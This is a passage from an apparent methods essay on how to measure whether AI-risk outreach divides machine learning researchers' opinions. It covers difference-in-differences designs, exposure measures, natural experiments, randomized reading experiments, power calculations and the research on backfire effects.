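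The subtraction gives the full effect of outreach only if the lightly exposed subfield received none. If it received half as much outreach as the heavily exposed subfield, and the effect on spread is proportional to the amount, the difference of 0.10 is only half of the full effect. Outreach then added 0.20 to the spread of the heavily exposed subfield and 0.10 to that of the lightly exposed one, and everything else added 0.10 to each.

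In general, the estimated effect of outreach is the difference divided by the gap in dose, which here is 1 − 0.5. If the lightly exposed subfield had received 80% of the dose, the estimated effect would be 0.50, and the spread would have shrunk by 0.20 without outreach. When two groups have similar exposure, a small mistake about the dose can reverse the conclusion, so analysts should look for groups whose exposure differs a lot.

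The assumption that the effect is proportional to the dose is also doubtful. Outreach adds to the variance of opinion partly because people react to it differently, and halving everyone's reaction cuts the variance of those reactions to a quarter. If people's reactions are unrelated to what they would otherwise have thought, the half dose in the example implies an effect of about 0.14 rather than 0.20.

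*Difference-in-Differences Estimators for Treatments Continuously Distributed at Every Period* (2022) covers cases where every group receives some treatment. Its estimators compare groups whose dose changed with groups that started at the same dose and stayed there. In machine learning, one could compare a subfield that went from three safety workshops a year to nine with one that stayed at three.

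All of these calculations need large samples. Even if answers follow a bell curve, with 300 respondents per subfield in each survey, the estimate of 0.10 would have a margin of error of about 0.21. Correcting for a half dose doubles both the estimate and the margin. Detecting an effect of 0.10 would take over 1,300 respondents per subfield in each survey, or about 5,400 answers in total, which is nearly twice as many as AI Impacts got from all subfields together in its largest survey.

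### When trends are parallel on one scale only

If a new model doubles everyone's odds and nobody does any outreach, the spread stays the same in log-odds, but in percentage points it grows by different amounts in different subfields. It grows by 3.6 points in a subfield where half the researchers say 1% and half say 10%, and by 5.8 points in one where half say 5% and half say 30%. An analyst who uses percentage points and thinks the second subfield received more outreach would wrongly attribute the extra 2.2 points to outreach.

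Fernández-Val and colleagues discuss Jonathan Roth and Pedro Sant'Anna's result that average trends are parallel on every scale only if nothing would have changed without the treatment, chance decided who received it, or some mixture of the two holds. AI researchers' opinions do change without outreach, and chance doesn't decide who receives it, so the analyst has to justify the choice of scale.

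A more thorough approach estimates every answer that the heavily exposed group would have given without outreach, and then calculates the spread of those answers. In 2006, Susan Athey and Guido Imbens proposed a method for this called changes-in-changes. For example, a researcher in the heavily exposed subfield might have said 5% in the first survey, when 60% of the lightly exposed subfield said 5% or less. The analyst then finds the number that 60% of the lightly exposed subfield gave or fell below in the second survey. If it is 3%, she assumes that the researcher would also have gone from 5% to 3% without outreach. She repeats this for every answer from the heavily exposed subfield.

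The method suits the problem well because it lets AI progress affect worried and sceptical people differently. But it assumes that the mix of people within each subfield stays the same, and the version that Fernández-Val and colleagues describe needs answers that vary continuously, whereas researchers answer in round numbers. If half of the lightly exposed subfield says exactly 5%, half of the ranking is tied, and the analyst can at best estimate a range.

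Fernández-Val and colleagues use a different method that handles round numbers more easily. It compares the share of each group at or below a given cutoff, such as 5%. Suppose this share rises from 50% to 70% in the lightly exposed subfield and starts at 90% in the heavily exposed one. Adding 20 percentage points to 90% would give an impossible 110%, but adding the lightly exposed subfield's change in log-odds gives about 95%. Repeating the calculation at every cutoff produces the whole distribution. If the estimated share falls as the cutoff rises, the analyst can reject the chosen scale, here log-odds.

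Their method also extends to two outcomes at once, so an analyst could use it to check whether outreach made researchers' opinions on different questions more correlated. For example, a researcher's view of extinction risk might have become a better predictor of her view of regulation.

*A Test for Treatment Heterogeneity under a Distributional Difference-in-Difference Framework* (2026) gives a formal test of whether a treatment changed the distribution of an outcome, even if the average stayed the same. A positive result would show that outreach had an effect, but not that it pushed opinions apart, since the distribution would also change if opinions converged.

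### Measuring exposure

Nobody keeps a record of how much outreach each researcher has received, so a study has to construct one.

| Measure | What to count | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talks and workshops | Seats filled per hundred researchers | Recordings reach people who weren't there |
| Funded posts | Safety grants, fellowships and jobs at each institution | The money also changes who works there |
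| Translations | Books and courses available in each language | Many researchers read the English version |
| Media mentions | Stories about extinction from AI in each country | They increase when AI itself makes news |
| Self-reported contact | Talks heard, letters read, conversations remembered | Memory may depend on opinion |

Self-reports are the only measure that captures private conversations, but they could make outreach seem to have caused a backlash even if it didn't. A researcher who was irritated by three invitations may remember all of them, while an indifferent colleague who also received three may remember only one. Annoyed people would then seem to have received more outreach. Counting events listed in public programmes avoids this bias, but someone who paid no attention at a workshop would still count as exposed.

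Familiarity with AI safety is a poor substitute for a measure of contact with outreach, because people can become familiar with a subject by seeking it out. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* links familiarity to concern. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a 2019 survey, found no significant link between familiarity and when people expected human-level AI. People with no recorded answer on familiarity did seem to expect it sooner, though that result fails a correction for the number of comparisons. Dropping them from an analysis might therefore remove people with unusual views.

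The safest plan is to finalize the exposure score before looking at anyone's opinions, and to repeat the analysis separately with each measure of exposure. If an effect appears only with the self-reported measure, selective memory is a likely explanation.

### Outreach goes where people are already interested

Speakers go where someone invites them, reading groups start where students want them, and funders choose among people who apply. Exposure to outreach therefore depends on existing opinion about AI risk.

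Mathematics provides a recent example. In the summer of 2026, Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematics for AI safety. In early September he announced a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman was very worried about extinction and saw little future for the kind of mathematical research he enjoyed. If AI was why he saw little future for it, AI progress in mathematics helped cause the outreach to mathematicians.

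Gowers joined the institute's advisory panel because he didn't know how worried he should be and decided he ought to think seriously about the question. He therefore encountered more of the arguments partly because he was already open to them.

This kind of selection can bias the result in either direction. If organisers target subfields where researchers are already arguing, disagreement there may have been growing faster before the outreach began, in which case the comparison will exaggerate its effect. If they prefer friendly departments with few sceptics, the comparison will probably underestimate the backlash that outreach would cause elsewhere.

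AI progress doesn't affect subfields equally either. A chatbot that writes fluent essays changes a language researcher's work more than a roboticist's. If language researchers also receive more outreach, subtracting the change among roboticists won't remove the effect of the chatbot.

The usual check is to compare earlier trends. Suppose that, between two surveys before the outreach, spread grew by 0.12 in the heavily exposed subfield and by 0.08 in the other. If that 0.04 gap would have continued without the outreach, the estimated effect falls from 0.10 to 0.06. Similar earlier trends would be reassuring, but they wouldn't rule out a later shock that hit only one subfield, as ChatGPT may have done.

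**Sensitivity bounds**, which Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth developed in a 2023 paper, show how large such a shock would have to be. The analyst allows trends to differ by up to some multiple of the largest gap seen earlier, rather than assuming they were parallel. If the earlier gap was 0.04, allowing a difference of the same size puts the effect between 0.06 and 0.14. Allowing twice as much puts it between 0.02 and 0.18, and at two and a half times the range reaches zero. Readers can then judge whether a difference that large is plausible. But these figures leave out sampling error. With a few hundred respondents, the earlier gap of 0.04 could be chance, in which case bounds based on it would mean little.

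**Placebo questions**, whose answers should depend on AI progress but not on outreach, can help here as they do when studying the effect of a single letter. If the spread of forecasts about when robots will fold laundry also grows faster in the heavily exposed subfield, the subfields would probably have diverged even without outreach. Zhang and colleagues compared the standard deviations of such forecasts in 2016 and 2019, but for whole samples, not by subfield. They had only about 36 forecasts per milestone, and they changed the question from when a milestone would be feasible to when somebody would have achieved it and made it public.

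**Synthetic controls** replace the single comparison group with a weighted mix, such as 60% computer vision and 40% robotics, whose past spread matches that of the exposed subfield. This works best with a long history, but only two of the AI Impacts surveys came before the letters of 2023. With a dozen subfields to mix, an analyst could match those two data points almost perfectly by luck.

None of these methods corrects for changes in who belongs to each group, such as worried researchers leaving computer vision for a heavily exposed subfield. Classifying people by where they worked before the outreach avoids most of this problem, but it requires a panel survey or at least a question about past work.

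### What is known about countries

The largest regional difference on record is in when researchers expect human-level AI to arrive. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Asian respondents expected it in 30 years and North Americans in 74. The median was 28 years for China and 76 for the United States. Respondents were counted as Asian if their undergraduate institution was in Asia. Many had since moved elsewhere, so the comparison doesn't reliably show who received outreach in 2016.

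Three years later, Zhang and colleagues found a gap in the same direction. They report that the Asian-educated group's timelines were 49% shorter than the North American group's, but their coefficients are on a logarithmic scale and correspond to 38% or 39%. They warn that the result doesn't survive a correction for multiple comparisons, and that inferring people's origin from their undergraduate country can misclassify up to a fifth of them.

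The two surveys allow a before-and-after comparison, but both took place before the letters of 2023, the definition of human-level AI changed between them, and the published regional results cover average timelines, not the spread of opinion about catastrophe. The 49 people whom Zhang and colleagues could match across both surveys are probably too few to compare regions. Only 14% of the people who responded again had an Asian undergraduate degree, compared with 29% of those who didn't. If the share was similar among the matched 49, about seven of them had such a degree.

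China would be the obvious comparison group if its researchers heard less outreach. In September 2026, when American AI executives were calling for a slowdown, DagensPS's *Svensk professor om AI-risken* described China as mostly silent about the threat. But public silence is weak evidence of what researchers hear or think. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) reports that an influential minority of Chinese scholars had voiced concern about existential risk. Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, compared AI to nuclear technology. Quotations from prominent people can't show how widely opinions vary or whether that variation has changed. No repeated survey of AI researchers in China seems to exist, so the most promising comparison has no baseline.

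In November 2026, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published a survey that asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, gave the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to give a number. Two months earlier, Fredrik Heintz, a computer science professor at Linköping University, had called the risk "low" but impossible to rule out, as DagensPS reported.

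Omni mentions no earlier round, so the survey can serve only as a baseline for a later study, and a few extreme answers could distort that comparison. If the three professors had said 70% and the other 47 people 5%, those three answers alone would have produced a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If a second survey happened to miss those three, Nordic experts would seem to have reached agreement.

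The international study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) questioned 272 experts three times in late 2025, but the changes between rounds don't measure the effect of outreach. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts see each other's ratings and reasons between rounds and can revise their own. Any convergence therefore reflects this organised discussion, and there was no comparison group without it. The public data could still provide a baseline, though the study counts financial losses above $100 billion as "catastrophic", which is far less severe than extinction.

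### What is known about subfields

People who choose to work on artificial general intelligence expect it sooner than others do. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) discusses an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which 72 of the 170 respondents were attending a conference on general intelligence. Those 72 typically predicted an earlier arrival than the rest. This is only one survey, and the conference attracted people who already took the idea seriously.

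The NLP Community Metasurvey of 2022 is more useful because it recorded a whole subfield's opinions before the letters of 2023. Repeating it would show how language researchers' opinions have changed since then. It would still lack a comparison group, which would require a matching 2022 survey of another subfield, such as robotics.

The individual responses to the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys are probably the best existing data for a before-and-after comparison. The question about five long-run outcomes had 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023. If the anonymized files identify respondents' region or subfield, an analyst could calculate the change in the spread of answers for each group and see whether it was larger where outreach was more intense. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys could still confound the comparison, and the smaller groups would have very few answers from 2022.

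For the field as a whole, Grace and colleagues publish standard deviations for the extinction questions. The standard deviation was 22.1 percentage points in 2022 and 23 in 2023 on the general wording, and 26.2 and 26 on the wording about loss of control. There is almost no increase in spread to attribute to either outreach or AI progress. Outreach could still have widened the spread if something else narrowed it by about as much. But anyone explaining how the 2023 letters split the field should first show that the field became more divided on some measure chosen in advance.

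### Gay rights and a backlash that didn't appear

Before the US Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, commentators on the left and right warned that moving too fast would turn the public against gay people. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2016) tested whether such a backlash happens. It defined backlash as a large, negative and lasting shift in opinion in response to an event.

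Bishin and colleagues recruited 2,402 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly gave each one of four invented news stories. In one story a court legalized gay marriage in Oregon, in another the state legislature did, and the third described a gay pride parade. The fourth, used as a control, was about gun control. They found no sign that the gay-rights stories made people more hostile, even among evangelical Christians and people who believe strongly in social hierarchy.

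Reading a story on a screen is limited exposure, so Bishin and colleagues also used a real event. UCI News' *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash* dates the survey to early June 2013. On 26 June, the Supreme Court announced two major rulings in favour of gay rights. In the following days, the researchers gave the control story to a new sample and compared the answers with those from before the rulings. Support for gay marriage, the strength of people's feelings about it and their warmth towards gay people had hardly changed.

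The two parts compensate for each other's weaknesses. The experiment had a proper comparison group but a weak treatment. The rulings were a strong treatment, but there was no unexposed group because the whole country heard about them. A large backlash is unlikely to have gone undetected in both. It was also sensible to look separately at the groups most likely to react, since an average can hide polarization.

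But a survey taken a few days later can't show what happens over years, and the result may not carry over to researchers. Bishin and colleagues asked whether backlash might occur among elites instead of the public. University of Michigan Press' *Grassroots America supports LBGTQ rights even when leaders do not* describes their later book as arguing that hostile leaders stirred up the opposition to gay rights. Prominent machine learning researchers are the leaders in their field, and a letter could provoke a dozen of them into years of public opposition while leaving most of the profession unmoved. An opinion survey would barely register that at first. Still, people who predict a backlash to AI outreach should have to produce evidence of one.

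### Accidents that decide who hears the message

The selection problem would disappear if chance decided which groups received outreach. Sometimes outreach happens to be distributed almost at random, which social scientists call a natural experiment.

Cancelled talks offer one possible comparison. If a speaker falls ill, the department that missed her talk resembles the departments that heard her, since all of them invited her. The analyst has to exclude talks cancelled because nobody registered or staff objected, since those cancellations depend on local opinion. The comparison also requires dozens of cancellations caused by chance events such as illness, and a survey of every department before its scheduled talk.

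Differences in when a book on AI risk is translated could be used to estimate how outreach affects public opinion. If the book comes out in Korean a year before it comes out in Japanese, the comparison is useful if the Japanese translator was slow, which has nothing to do with Japanese opinion, but not if the Japanese publisher waited because it expected weak demand. Among researchers, the difference in exposure may be tiny, because those who care can read the book in English.

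Conference locations offer a better comparison, at least in theory. Major conferences move between cities, and organisers usually choose the city long before anyone knows what researchers will be arguing about that year. If a conference with a large AI safety workshop came to a region for the first time, an analyst could survey researchers who live there and researchers in a similar region far away, before and after the conference.

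One flaw is that the conference also lets local researchers see new models, meet recruiters from AI companies and hear about results before they are published. If the same conference has visited another new region without a safety workshop, comparing the two visits would help to separate the workshop's effect from the conference's other effects.

A worse problem is that researchers choose whether to attend a safety workshop, so a fair comparison has to include everyone in the region, which dilutes the effect. Suppose a tenth of the region's researchers attend an extremely divisive workshop. It moves half of them from, say, 5% to 12.5% and the other half from 5% to 2%, or by the same amounts in log-odds from wherever they started. If the spread was 1.20 before, it rises to about 1.56 among those who attended but only to 1.24 across the whole region. Detecting that regional change would take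 roughly 6,700 answers per region in each survey, and hardly any region has that many machine learning researchers, let alone that many who answer surveys.

Restricting the study to people who registered for the workshop would avoid diluting the effect with people who never planned to attend. Some registrants will fail to get a visa in time, and the analyst can compare them with those who attended. But visa problems depend heavily on nationality, and researchers educated in different regions already gave very different forecasts in 2016. The analyst would therefore have to compare people with the same passport who did and didn't get a consulate appointment in time.

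## Randomly assigning researchers to read different messages

Comparing audiences is difficult because researchers choose their subfields, and the talks they attend, partly based on what they already think. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly assigning what each researcher reads. If half of a sample reads an argument that AI poses risks and the other half reads a neutral text, both halves are exposed to the same AI news during the study. A difference between them that is too large to be chance then comes from the argument, provided that few people drop out of either half.

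AI researchers do take part in experiments of this kind. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked researchers and members of the public whether they would support a hypothetical AI project, randomly assigning them a control version of the question, a version with safeguards, or a version without them. But that study was about whether AI systems might have experiences. Only one published study seems to have randomly assigned AI researchers different readings about AI risk, and it was far too small to be conclusive.

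### How to set up the experiment

Suppose an organisation wants to know whether a four-page case for AI risk would divide machine learning researchers. It sends them a short questionnaire about their views. A few weeks later, it randomly assigns each person to one of five groups and gives each group four pages to read.

| What the group reads | Whose endorsement appears on it |
| --- | --- |
| A technical argument, based on how current AI systems misbehave | A machine learning professor |
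| The same technical argument | The director of an AI safety organisation |
| A philosophical argument about what a smarter-than-human system would do | The professor |
| The same philosophical argument | The director |
| A placebo of the same length, about the design of computer chips | The professor on half the copies, the director on the rest |

The experiment can test whether the argument matters by comparing everyone who read the technical argument with everyone who read the philosophical one, and whether the messenger matters by comparing everyone who saw the professor's name on an argument with everyone who saw the director's.

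The endorsements have to be genuine. When Vael Gates and Collin Burns published their pilot study of introductory readings, one reader suggested repeating it with the authors' names swapped, so that a respected machine learning researcher would seem to have written one of the unpopular pieces. That would be informative, but participants would probably find out, and researchers who learn that an AI safety group lied to them have good reason to become hostile. It is safer to have the professor and the director each endorse both arguments and the chip article, and to show only one endorsement on each copy.

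A placebo is necessary because people change their answers for all sorts of reasons. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes informal polls in which about 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something similar, read one of eleven arguments, and then gave a second estimate. The pollsters introduced one argument, a decoy, as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling of the eleven, and overall its results looked much like the others'.

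In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. A placebo is needed to tell whether the 15% was a backlash, since some people may have changed their answer by accident. People changed their answers more often, in both directions, when they answered with a slider, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice.

The first questionnaire can also influence people. Scientific American reports that Dietterich, who turned down the AI Impacts survey, argued that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses an existential threat. If he is right, the questionnaire gives the placebo group a little outreach too. A reserve group that skips the first questionnaire would reveal this effect, as in a panel survey.

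What the organisers tell participants could also affect the results. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found, in experiments with 3,208 participants, that warning people about persuasion by AI made the persuasion less effective. A consent form that announces a test of arguments for AI risk could have a similar effect. An invitation to "a study of how researchers evaluate writing about AI", with a full explanation at the end, would be honest and reveal less about the study's purpose.

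Everyone answers the same questions right after reading, to show whether the text had any effect, and again a month later, to show how much of that effect lasted. The second round is needed because, right after reading, participants may be trying to please the experimenter or may be only briefly annoyed.

The questions should also cover hostility and willingness to collaborate, because a sceptic who already puts the risk at 1% can barely lower that estimate. Better still, the organisers could offer every participant a free place at a technical workshop and record who accepts.

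Finally, the organisers should publish their main tests before they collect any data, including one for whether the text pushed opinions apart. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which reports two experiments with messages about science funding and satellites, comes close to this model. The experimenters used a placebo and registered their hypotheses, but their registered plan did not include their quantile analyses, which can show whether a message affected high and low answers differently. Unregistered analyses are fine for finding ideas, but whether outreach backfired is a contentious question, and people who dislike the result are unlikely to accept a test that the analysts chose after seeing the answers.

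### Four readings and 111 experts

The one experiment on AI experts is in Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, and 111 responded. Each was assigned one of four readings by the survey software:

- An excerpt from "Of Myths and Moonshine" by Stuart Russell, who summarizes the worry about alignment and is a textbook author whom most researchers respect.
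- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, an influential warning that concentrates on other technologies.
- "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a vivid and emotional account of the near future.
- A WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, which served as the baseline because it mentions neither general intelligence nor existential risk.

Before and after the reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale. Field extracted objections from 42 of Gates's interviews with AI experts, with help from Anthropic's language model Claude, and based the statements on the most common ones.

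After reading, participants agreed slightly less that the risks are overstated and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Neither shift was statistically significant.

This tells us very little, because only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups that small, a comparison of two texts has an 80% chance of detecting an effect (80% "power") only if the effect is at least about 0.84 standard deviations of the answers. Answers to the statement about overstated risks had a standard deviation of 1.19, so the reading would have had to move the average answer by a full point on the five-point scale, which a five-minute reading hardly ever does.

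A better analysis could have detected smaller effects. If each person's answers before and after the reading are correlated at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers and pooling the three readings that warn about technology lowers the smallest detectable effect to about 0.4 standard deviations. Even then, the study would probably have missed an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, whether the readings had persuaded people or put them off.

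Field suggests that participants resisted the texts because they had coherent worldviews, and that some may have been defensive. Some do sound defensive, such as one who complained that the reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But the data fit modest persuasion, modest backlash, or a mixture of the two that cancels out, and he didn't test whether the spread of opinions changed or question people again later.

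The baseline article was not ideal either. It avoids the topic of extinction, but an article about stopping malicious uses of AI might itself make people more worried about AI, or reassure them that someone is dealing with the problem. Also, 24 people didn't get past the reading. A future study should report how many people quit while reading each text, since some may quit because they dislike what it says.

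### Does familiarity cause concern?

Field bases his more confident conclusion on participants' familiarity with AI safety terms, which he didn't randomize. One term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Similarly, 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) thought that we can always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the others. He infers that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, and that outreach should therefore start by teaching the concepts.

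A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and the way Field recruited people could explain most of that. About 9% of his participants were AI safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship programme in the subject. They averaged 1.57 on the statement that risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27. If the safety researchers also scored 2.3 points higher than everyone else on a familiarity scale from 0 to 4, with a standard deviation of 1.3, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.21, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other 91%.

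So the finding may show only that people who work on AI safety know its vocabulary and worry about AI. Recalculating the correlation without those people would be an easy check. To find out whether teaching the concepts makes people worry, an experimenter has to teach the concepts to some people and not others. Randomly assigning the readings did this on a very small scale.

(The paper's abstract says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. The body gives 21% as the share who said they knew it at least "a fair amount".)

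### Why liking a text isn't enough

In 2022, the 28 participants in the Gates and Burns pilot rated eight articles and talks from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, agreed with them and found them informative. Jacob Steinhardt's "More Is Different for AI" ranked highest, and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI ranked lowest.

Readers of the results soon noticed that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, while Carlsmith argues directly for the conclusion that many researchers reject. The ranking may therefore partly measure how little each author asked the audience to believe, and a good article on an unrelated topic might have ranked first.

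Nobody asked the participants whether they had changed their minds, and the answer would have been hard to interpret, because the same people read all eight pieces in a set order. There was an awkwardness about the messenger, too. Gates's own talk came second, and participants probably knew that the person who gave it was running the study and hadn't paid them yet. (Gates replied that they had seemed quite happy to criticise.)

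People can approve of an argument without being persuaded by it. The decoy about music was the third most compelling argument in the AI Impacts poll but the third worst at raising people's estimates. In Field's study, participants thought Russell's piece was the most plausible of the four, yet their beliefs didn't change detectably more than other people's. A text can also persuade people who dislike it, since a researcher may hate a text and still be unable to forget it. The texts at the bottom of the Gates and Burns ranking are therefore the most interesting to test in an experiment.

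### What AI-risk messages do to the public

Experiments with the general public are larger, and most find that warnings make people more worried.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments, three preregistered ones with 10,800 American and British participants. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as an existential threat, while a control group read nothing. On a scale from 1 to 5, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If those ratings varied about as much as the answers in Field's study, these effects are between a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation. Because the control group read nothing, part of the effect could come simply from reading about AI.

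Hoes and Gilardi also tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as AI ethics researchers have complained. They found no consistent evidence that it does. People who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms lower in the second experiment, but not in the third.

Averages like these can't show whether the headlines pushed people apart. A master's thesis at Oxford gives a better idea of what to look for. Johanna, in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, reports an experiment in which 1,200 Americans read a frightening article, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or none, and then rated the risk from 1 to 7. The frightening article cut the share who chose the lowest rating to a third of what it was in the control group, and raised the share who chose the highest from 2% to 9%. Neither change looks like backlash. But they affect the spread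 in opposite ways, because emptying the bottom of the scale brings opinions together and filling the top moves them apart. Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which would probably matter more among researchers. (Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.)

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) included a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe risks, mainly to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views. The 97 people who read it did come away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society, and the evidence for that change was overwhelming. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed their views about humans losing control of AI, which is closer to the dispute among researchers.

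These people also seemed to lose confidence in safety testing, but they answered different questions about it before and after reading. If people tend to answer the later questions more pessimistically, confidence would appear to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The 718 people who read neutral packets in the same study were an obvious comparison group, but Hou and colleagues tested the change only within the Doomsday group.

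They also excluded people who failed a reading test, which removed 19% of those who got one of the neutral packets on language models but only 3% of the Doomsday readers. In an experiment on researchers, such a rule could remove sceptics who skimmed the text because it irritated them. The analysis should include everyone who was randomly assigned a text.

Messages that work on the public seem unlikely to work on researchers. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment with 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia, in which stories about AI risks raised concern more when they described an individual victim than when they gave statistics. The most compelling story was about a fictional victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. Researchers in the Gates and Burns pilot complained about speculation and an emphasis on fear, so a story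 like that could easily make them less concerned. Even the public is hard to mobilize over existential risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 people in which that theme had the least potential to mobilize people, while jobs and children had the most.

The AI Impacts polls also show that a lower estimate isn't always a sign of backlash. When the pollsters listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate and only 7 raised it, perhaps because the counterarguments convinced them. The argument that experts give extinction a substantial probability, for example 5%, raised estimates least. The average participant had started at 24%, and someone at 24% who learns that experts say 5% has a good reason to lower their estimate. Among researchers, the same argument might lower the estimates of the worried and raise those of sceptics,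 which would narrow the split.

### How many researchers it would take

The number of people needed in each group depends on the size of the effect and on how well earlier answers predict later ones. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the averages of two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, it is roughly

> n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations and r is the correlation between each person's earlier and later answers. Without an earlier measurement, r is zero.

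| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group, no earlier answers | People per group, earlier answers correlated at 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 250 | 90 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 2,260 |

*The As-If Machine* gives a real example of the same arithmetic, with a target of 300 people per group for an effect of 0.23.

A study of about 260 researchers could detect the effect of a text if it were as large as the effect of headlines on the public and the researchers had also answered an earlier questionnaire. But most researchers have heard the arguments before, so the effect is probably smaller. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would be about 2.3 percentage points on the AI Impacts extinction question.

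A survey of the whole field gets roughly 2,000 answers. Without an earlier questionnaire, a comparison between one text and a placebo would need 3,140 people to detect an effect of 0.1, which is more than such a survey would get. With an earlier questionnaire, it would need 1,130. The five-group design needs only about 1,700, with 565 people reading the placebo and about 280 in each of the other groups, because everyone who reads an argument counts toward both the comparison of arguments and the comparison of messengers. The study could detect whether the director's name does more damage to one argument than to the other only if the difference were about 0.2 or larger.

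So the experiment is only just feasible. If 2,000 people fill in the first questionnaire and 30% never come back, only 1,400 will remain, so paying people to finish would be worth the cost.

Detecting polarization is a separate problem from detecting an average effect. Suppose the first questionnaire is used to divide researchers into a more worried half and a more sceptical half, and a text moves the worried half 0.2 standard deviations towards concern but doesn't move the sceptical half. The average effect is 0.1 standard deviations, and the standard deviation of opinion grows by about 7%. Detecting that growth by comparing the spread of opinion in the two randomly assigned groups would take about 1,900 people per group, even if answers follow a bell curve. Comparing the text's effect on the worried half with its effect on the sceptical half would take only 565 per group. This comparison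 of effects should be the main registered test, with the comparison of spreads as a supplement.

The halves have to come from the first questionnaire, before anyone has read anything. With 565 people per group, there would be about 280 sceptics in each, enough to detect a backlash among them of around 0.14 standard deviations. (Even then, the experiment could give only a range for how many individuals hardened.)

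The test would miss a text that shifted the views of a random half of researchers, regardless of their earlier views. Such a text would increase the standard deviation by only about 0.5%, which would take over 300,000 people per group to detect. Missing this effect would matter little, because the field would be hardly more divided than before.

This method measures the effect of the text only on researchers who agree to take part. If sceptics decline, as Dietterich did, the comparison between groups is still fair, but the participants are less sceptical than machine learning researchers as a whole.

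### Do arguments backfire?

The belief that a good argument can strengthen its opponents' views comes in large part from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). In four experiments, people read mock news articles that contained a politician's misleading claim, either with or without a correction. The corrections often failed to change the minds of the people whose side the claim favoured. In the most famous result, conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it did, which Nyhan and Reifler called a "backfire effect", according to Poynter (2016), a journalism institute.

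The original sample was small. Graph Paper Diaries' *5 Things You Should Know About the “Backfire Effect”*, a blog post, reports 130 college students, a quarter of them conservative. That is about 16 conservatives with the correction and 16 without, fewer per group than in Field's experiment.

Larger studies mostly failed to find the effect. Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, and none of the corrections backfired. An earlier report of their work, which Poynter covered, found a backfire on one of 36 issues, again the Iraqi weapons. They also tried a simpler wording of that correction. Political opinions made some difference. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly changed beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

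These corrections concerned facts that people could look up, unlike the probability of an AI catastrophe. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock came closer to the AI case in 2020, with three large survey experiments in which people read evidence about gun control, the minimum wage or capital punishment. They found no backlash either, and people on both sides tended to move in the direction of the evidence. If both sides move by about the same amount, they still disagree as much as before, but the argument hasn't polarized them.

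Two other experiments did push people apart, and in both of them the messenger belonged to one side. In a 2023 study of 4,260 Americans, Floyd Zhang randomly assigned some to learn that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and were less likely to ask for its articles about Covid vaccines. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and there was little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates.

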